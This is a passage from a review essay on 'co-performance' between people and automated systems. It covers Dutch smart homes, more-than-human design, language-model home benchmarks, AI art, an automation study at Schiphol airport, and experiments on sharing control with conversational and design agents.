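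The sample also limits the findings, because all the examples that van Beek and colleagues use to illustrate the three kinds of conflict come from the six houses with the same installation. Some of the problems may reflect the choices made in that project rather than smart homes in general. The large number of tenants could also have affected the results in either direction. Van Beek and colleagues suggest that tenants may accept a system because experts chose it, or may struggle with it more because they cannot replace it.

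They also report no measurements of energy use, although saving energy was a main reason for installing the systems. They reason that a house loses heat when people open windows while the heating is on, so it may use more energy than its designers predicted. This is plausible, but the study does not show how much extra energy any household used, or whether the households' workarounds saved energy.

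One of their proposals for saving energy is a thermostat that gradually lowers its set temperature, so that residents have to act if they want to stay warm. They present this as a way to start a negotiation with residents, who can always turn the heating back up. But it uses the designers' power over the default setting, which Kuijer and Giaccardi had worried about when they introduced co-performance in 2018. It would also be hardest on people who have trouble operating the thermostat.

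### From homes to more-than-human design

Van Beek and colleagues call their approach more-than-human, a term they take partly from Giaccardi and Redström's *Technology and More-Than-Human Design* (2020). More-than-human design starts from relations between people, technologies and other beings rather than from the needs of a single user. Giaccardi and Redström argue that designers have long treated products as tools that do nothing until somebody picks them up. This works for a hammer, but connected products exchange data with other systems, receive constant updates, and may adapt to what people do. The same product can also serve different purposes for different people. For example, users share events with friends on Facebook, while advertisers use it to market their products.

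They conclude that designers should pay less attention to the function they delegate to a product and more to the co-performance of people and things. They want designers to aim for responsiveness, meaning that people and things can keep responding to each other as circumstances change. They say this matters more than having "the fairest machine learning model or the most explainable algorithm". An everyday example comes from a Dutch living room, where Gemma turned on the underfloor heating when her feet were cold and turned it off when the room became too warm.

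Giaccardi and Redström say they are not proposing rights for technology. But they write about what things "want to do", which goes further than the 2018 paper, where the motives in a co-performance came from people. Their argument is conceptual and includes no study of users. They also leave open how responsiveness would work on a platform such as Facebook, where an individual user has much less influence over the system than Gemma has over her floor heating.

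### Personal agents and imagined homes

Other researchers have used co-performance more loosely. Kim and Lim (2019), in *Co-Performing Agent*, made it the basis of a personal agent that learns about its user. They argued that such an agent serves users better if users cooperate with it, for instance by giving it information and feedback, and they wanted to encourage users to see it as a partner. They tested the idea in a two-month exploratory study using the Wizard of Oz technique, in which participants had text conversations on a phone with a hidden person playing the agent.

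The concept clearly guided this work, but Kim and Lim used it more narrowly. For them, co-performing mostly means helping the agent learn, not taking a judgement back from it. The study is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about agents, because a person supplied the agent's intelligence. It is still relevant to how people respond when an agent keeps asking for their help.

In *Learning Systems versus Future Everyday Domestic Life*, Viaene, Kuijer and Funk (2021) imagined learning systems in three household practices in 2030: waking up, shopping for groceries, and heating or cooling the home. For each practice, they wrote one scene in which the system works perfectly and another in which something unexpected happens. In one of the unexpected scenes, a resident with a day off turns off the alarm but then gets up to go to the bathroom. The system registers this as the start of the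 day and carries on with the morning routine. In another, the resident leaves on an unplanned holiday and the system keeps ordering food, which spoils.

Viaene and colleagues took their basic method from the sociologist Yolande Strengers and her colleagues, who use imagined practices to explore future energy use. Drawing on co-performance, they also told the scenes from the points of view of the resident, the system and the designer, and extended the idea of a crisis of routine to the system, which has no learned pattern to follow when a resident's plans change.

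They then asked four design researchers to comment on the scenes. One wondered whether anybody needs a system that decides what to eat, and pointed out that a former partner who still had access could use a smart home to harass someone. Viaene and colleagues sorted the problems into technological limitations, communication, agency and data use. They acknowledge that earlier research had identified many, if not all, of these problems. The scenes can help designers think of problems early, but they don't show how common those problems will be. Viaene and colleagues also asked whether residents should have to become more predictable to suit a system. Gemma and Gideon's shower schedule suggests that some people already adapt to much simpler automation.

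Nicenboim, Giaccardi and Redström's *From explanations to shared understandings of AI* (2022) is related to co-performance mainly through its authors and general approach. Van Beek and colleagues list it among the works that applied the concept, but its abstract refers only to more-than-human design. Nicenboim and her co-authors argue that people build up an understanding of an AI system in everyday life rather than from a single explanation, and that this understanding changes as they keep using the system. They recommend that designers look across different AI systems and expose their failures, so that people can see what the systems can and cannot do. Similarly, Louise learned more about her heating from the dog and the draughts than from the display.

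### Homes run with language models

The automation in the Dutch homes depended on sensors, schedules and fixed thresholds. Researchers have since begun to test language models as home controllers. *HomeBench* (2025) tests them with valid and invalid instructions for one or more devices, and *SimuHome* (2025) accounts for time and the state of the home. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can reason and act in a smart home, and *PEC-Home* (2026) deals with people leaving out more and more of a spoken command.

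These are useful skills. A resident who could tell the house to keep the landing light on until midnight would not need to find a hidden settings page. But benchmarks of this kind can only score an agent against answers that someone has chosen in advance, and the Dutch study suggests that such answers are hard to choose for many household decisions. Suppose Louise asks an agent to turn down the heating while she is out. If it does, she may save very little energy. If it keeps the heating on, it repeats the behaviour she objected to. A language model could at least explain the problem and let her decide, which her thermostat could not do. Researchers would have to study such agents in homes over time to find out whether residents would welcome that conversation.

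### Artists and generative AI

In art, "co-performance" has come to describe how people work with generative AI. In a 2024 paper, Bomba and colleagues looked back at a project in which an artist worked with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that had been further trained on people's accounts of eating psychedelic mushrooms. They described the artist and the model as moving between the roles of choreographer and performer, and concluded that the work should not be credited to a single, separate author. Colella's *The language of the digital air* includes their term "entangled authorship" among the new concepts that scholars have proposed for writing with language models.

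Bomba's doctoral thesis, *Agency and authorship in AI art* (2026), extended this research with three case studies involving six artists. He found that the artists deliberately used a model's errors, because glitches and false statements can reveal something about the data and labour behind it. Bomba was both researcher and curator, which gave him close access to the artists but also made him part of what he was studying.

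Bomba's thesis uses the word "co-performance" throughout, but it draws on agential realism and speech act theory rather than practice theory. Agential realism, the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's theory, holds that agency arises within relations. Speech act theory examines what people do with words. Bomba takes from it the idea of a perlocutionary effect, which is what an utterance brings about in the person who receives it, such as alarm or a change of mind. A model's output can send an artist in a new direction even though the model intended nothing by it, and the artist remains accountable for the work.

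## Deciding what to delegate: the airport study and work with AI agents

People at home can often work out the division of roles as they go along. An organisation that buys automation for its staff has to decide much of it beforehand, because it must choose a supplier, sign a contract and meet safety rules. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues applied co-performance to this setting in a study of Amsterdam Airport Schiphol, presented in October 2026 at NordiCHI, the Nordic HCI conference.

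### Three other accounts of people and automation

Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues compare co-performance with three established accounts. One is levels of automation, a family of models that describe how much of a task the machine does and how much the person does. Early models assigned each function to the person or the machine once, at design time. In later research on adaptive automation, the assignment could change during operation. For instance, a control system might take over a routine task when the operator's workload gets too high, and hand it back afterwards.

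The idea that roles shift therefore did not originate with co-performance. According to Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues, adaptive automation shifts roles by criteria set in advance, while in a co-performance people also renegotiate which assignment is right. This difference would shrink if operators could revise the criteria themselves, which adaptive automation does not rule out.

Researchers who study distributed cognition treat thinking as something people and their tools do together, and trace how information moves between them. A classic case is a ship's bridge, where the crew, charts and instruments jointly establish the ship's position. This approach is close to co-performance, but these researchers pay less explicit attention to how people keep renegotiating what counts as doing the job well.

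Research on trust in automation looks at how people come to rely on a machine and whether their trust matches what it can do. Co-performance is about disagreements over what the machine should do. For example, a resident may trust a thermostat completely to hold 20°C and still think it wrong to heat an empty house.

Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues accept that each of these accounts covers things co-performance does not. They chose co-performance because they wanted to know how design decisions and events during use affect each other. Research on trust would be more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether operators will rely too heavily on an alarm.

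### Five principles

To apply the concept to workplaces, Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues drew five design principles from earlier co-performance research:

- Design for recursive adaptation: leave systems open enough for the people who use them to rearrange, since design continues after delivery.
- Delegate according to capabilities: give people and machines the tasks that suit them, and keep socially complex judgements away from machines that lack the experience to make them.
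- Enable mutual responsiveness: let people step in by hand, change their surroundings or reprogram the system, instead of optimising one fixed arrangement.
- Design productive friction: treat everyday crises as chances to improve the arrangement, and build in minor difficulties that people can learn from without much distress.
- Support co-learning over time: allow for the long time people and machines need to adjust to each other, and for their different ways of learning.

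The principle about capabilities uses a distinction from Kuijer's washing machine chapter, *Automated artefacts as co-performers of social practices*. People carry out a mimeomorphic action in the same way each time, while a polymorphic action has to change with the social context. (The sociologist Harry Collins, who helped devise the distinction, spells the second term "polimorphic".) Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate this with a salute and a greeting. A soldier can salute again by repeating the same arm movement, but somebody who greets everyone in exactly the same way will sooner or later seem hostile, foreign, mad or joking. Laundry involves both kinds of action. A machine can spin a drum at the same speed every time, but how clean a shirt needs to be depends on whether its owner is going to a job interview or painting a fence.

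The word "delegate" marks a change of emphasis from 2018, when Kuijer and Giaccardi preferred to talk about appropriateness "rather than autonomy and distribution of agency (or delegation)". They already wanted roles to suit different capabilities, so the new principle does not contradict them. But a design team could easily read it as an instruction to divide tasks between people and agents before anybody has used the system, which is the habit co-performance was meant to correct. The team can avoid this by applying the other principles too.

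### Who is able to judge, and who has the right to

A division of tasks based on capabilities lasts only as long as the capabilities stay the same. Kuijer and Giaccardi wrote that people suit certain tasks "at least for now". They also imagined future devices, connected to many databases, that would work with more context than people could comprehend or adjust.

Language models have since made it harder to separate human work from work a machine can do. A model can write one greeting for a grieving colleague and another for an old friend, the kind of variation that was supposed to identify human work. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledged "startling improvements" in how such models handle language, but argued that they had no moral compass, because they produced fabrications as fluently as facts.

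Collins and Thorne argue that language models still lack the unwritten knowledge that experts pick up by talking to each other. Collins had once asked gravitational wave physicists about a paper that rejected the standard way of building detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to follow it up. They recognised it partly by its style and partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Scientists learn to make such decisions in conversations that, according to Collins and Thorne, language models do not currently have access to. An agent that sat in on an organisation's meetings might have access to some of these conversations.

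They also describe a variant of the Monty Hall probability puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and language models solved about a year later. They then invented a new variant, on which models and people gave very different answers, and they expect models to solve that one too. They think the models improve because people write about the puzzles or correct the models by hand, not because the models reason better. Whatever the cause, a designer who had assigned tasks based on what models got wrong in 2023 would soon have had to reassign them.

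The ability to make a judgement is also different from the authority to make it. Suppose a heating agent could predict exactly which temperature each member of a family would choose. If two of them disagreed, the prediction would not settle whose preference should win. People may also want to keep a decision because they will have to answer for it, as airport staff would if a driverless vehicle hit someone. The principle, as Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues word it, relies on ability alone, which becomes a weaker reason to leave decisions to people as models improve. Kuijer and Giaccardi asked in 2018 whose idea of appropriate practice should carry more weight, and that question would remain even if machines judged perfectly.

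### Automating an airport

Schiphol began a 30-year automation programme in 2020, in response to staff shortages, limited capacity and sustainability goals. It wants the airside, the restricted area where aircraft move and ground crews service them, to be fully autonomous by 2050. The projects include baggage robots, driverless buses, automated boarding bridges and the autonomous wheelchair.

An innovation department of about ten people starts these projects. Its members look for suppliers, run tenders and pilot tests, and propose what the airport should scale up. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues interviewed nine of them, including three team leaders, for 45 to 75 minutes each. The researchers grouped the answers into six themes, compared each theme with the five principles, and checked a draft of their findings with three interviewees.

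The department treated full automation as the goal and seldom asked which parts of a job suited a person. One interviewee described the driverless buses as a "one-on-one replacement" for the existing ones. The 2050 vision was supposed to change as the airport learned, but some staff saw it as fixed. Two of them said reorganising an existing process could sometimes be simpler than automating it.

The department also considered workers late, planning who would do what around a machine only after showing that the machine worked. One interviewee sensibly explained that detailed planning with many experts is wasted if the technology turns out to be wrong for the airport. But by then the department had usually settled on the type of system, and workers had to fit in around it. Another interviewee said that such questions came up "too late in the game". The staff also disagreed about what should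 happen when a machine fails. Twenty-six employees had learned how to reset the wheelchair, while one interviewee thought a fallback might be unnecessary once the technology was proven. When workers objected to a baggage robot, the department tried to "shift the mindset of people".

Learning mostly stopped when the pilot tests ended. The department used the tests to find faults and prove that the technology was ready. A second department would then scale it up, and a third would use it. Even proving that the technology was ready was hard. One driverless bus drove a route for ten months in a row, and some people at the airport still did not consider it safe enough.

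Practice at Schiphol was strongly in line with co-performance on one point. The staff insisted on testing machines at the airport itself, because neither they nor the suppliers could predict everything that would happen there. In one trial, an autonomous baggage vehicle stopped while driving in snow. The cause was the snow that crews had piled up at the roadside, not the snow on the road. The vehicle registered the piles as obstacles, although a driver would have gone past them. The interviewee who described this concluded that the crews would have to clear more of the road.

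The trial served its purpose, but the conclusion is one-sided. Kuijer and Giaccardi warned that practices change to suit what devices can do, and here the snow crews would take on extra work so that the vehicle could keep going. The supplier could instead improve how the vehicle recognises obstacles, or somebody could confirm remotely that the way is clear. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues see the department's growing willingness to adapt airport operations to the products on the market as a sign of flexibility, but it may just mean more work for the people who have to adapt.

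### Limits of the study and gaps in the theory

Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues did not interview the snow crews or any other frontline workers. They acknowledge that they heard only one side and that findings from a single airport may not apply elsewhere. The lead author works in the innovation department one or two days a week, which gave the team unusually good access but may have made the interviewees more guarded and the analysis less critical. Royal Schiphol Group, which runs the airport, paid for part of the research.

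The standard used to judge the airport is not independent either, because Giaccardi co-wrote the airport study and four of the five works behind the principles. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues say they relied on the theory partly to keep their own preference for participatory automation in check, but the theory also favors it. The tensions they report show where Schiphol departs from co-performance, but not that its automation turns out worse. The airport discontinued many projects after long pilots, but the study doesn't compare them with projects that involved workers from the start.

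Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues also criticise co-performance theory for not spelling out how lessons from use get back to developers, even though Kuijer and Giaccardi had claimed that everyday practice shapes later designs. Lessons from a home may never reach the developers. An airport has an advantage because its innovation staff, workers and suppliers are in closer contact. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues suggest a shared log where workers can record small mismatches, and contracts that give the airport the right to reconfigure what it buys.

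Their other criticism concerns friction. Most co-performance research comes from homes, where a serious failure might mean a cold shower. At an airport, one failure can disrupt many other operations, and the staff said that safety rules left no room for spontaneous changes. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues propose that after a breakdown, the airport should review the arrangement with workers before putting the system back into use. People could then learn from failures that happen anyway, which is much easier to justify near aircraft than deliberately adding difficulties.

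### Sharing the work as it happens

Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, applied the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity to robots, smart products and software agents. For Bratman, collaborators are committed to the joint activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and are ready to support each other. In Cila's example, two flatmates agree that one will vacuum the living room before work and the other will mop it in the evening, and then have nothing more to do with each other. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation", which falls short of collaboration. A fixed division of tasks between ground crews and machines is similar, except that the crews may never have agreed to it.

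Cila organised existing research around these three requirements and turned it into 11 questions for designers, without running an experiment. The requirement of support is a useful addition, because the five principles barely cover when a machine should offer or ask for help. However, Bratman was describing pairs of equals, and he excluded institutions with lines of authority, such as an orchestra that follows its conductor. His account therefore suits one person working with one agent better than it suits an airport. It also depends on shared intentions, whereas Kuijer and Giaccardi hold that the purposes in a co-performance come from people.

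Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025), in *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*, found that the attention it takes to respond to an agent can cancel out the benefit of having one. Their experiment is a good test of the possible drawbacks of sharing control, although they did not design it to test co-performance. In each of 18 pairs, one person held three five-minute voice calls with the other about fictional student profiles while secretly doing sums. In one call, they had no agent. In another, an agent did all the talking, using recorded clips of the person's own voice, and the person could neither listen nor step in. In the remaining call, the person could listen and speak at any time, and the agent filled the gaps.

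People got the most sums right when the agent had full control. They got 33% fewer right with no agent and 36% fewer when they shared control with it, so sharing control removed the whole gain. When they shared control, the agent supplied about 40% of the words on their side of the call, and they hardly ever interrupted it. But 11 of the 18 people said they felt compelled to follow the conversation closely.

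Full delegation also had a drawback. Half of the users were uncomfortable about being shut out of the call, and they rated the conversation lower than when they took part. The people on the other end noticed little, and only three suspected automation. All the users were new to such an agent, and its recorded clips sometimes didn't fit the conversation, so they had good reason to check on it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that a better agent would solve the problem entirely, because users wanted it to answer as they would have.

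*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, first released in March 2026) began with ten professional designers sharing a workspace with an agent that worked step by step in the design program Figma. Seeing the steps made the designers want to join in, but the agent sometimes misread or undid their edits, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening. Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which could tell its own edits from the designer's and change its plan to suit the designer's edits.

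Twelve other designers each used CLEO to make part of one web page and the whole of another, and later explained their choices while watching recordings. Son and colleagues analysed 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. A designer could do several things in the same turn:

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
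| Worked alongside it, for example by editing or copying its unfinished work | 33.73% |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 7.06% |

The designers kept changing roles within a single task. They tended to leave the agent alone when their own work mattered more, and returned to it when that work needed less attention. Some stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was doing it badly, which Son and colleagues expect to happen less as agents improve. Others wanted to use a result early, refine a detail, or follow up an idea prompted by the agent's half-finished work. Designers could still step in for those reasons with better agents, although an agent that finished almost instantly would leave no unfinished work for them to join.

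The study shows what 12 designers did over a short period with an agent built for joint work. Son and colleagues did not compare CLEO with an agent that worked alone, so they cannot say whether joining in produced better pages or saved time.

The two studies also differ in what people were paying attention to. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, users had a separate job to do, and watching the agent took attention away from their sums. The designers and CLEO were usually working on the same page, so watching the agent could help the designers with their own part. This may explain why sharing was a burden in the first study and attractive in the second, though neither team tested it. If this explanation is right, asking ground workers at Schiphol to watch a driverless vehicle while they do another job would be a poor way to involve them. They could contribute more by helping to decide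 how the vehicle should behave around them and by reviewing what it did.
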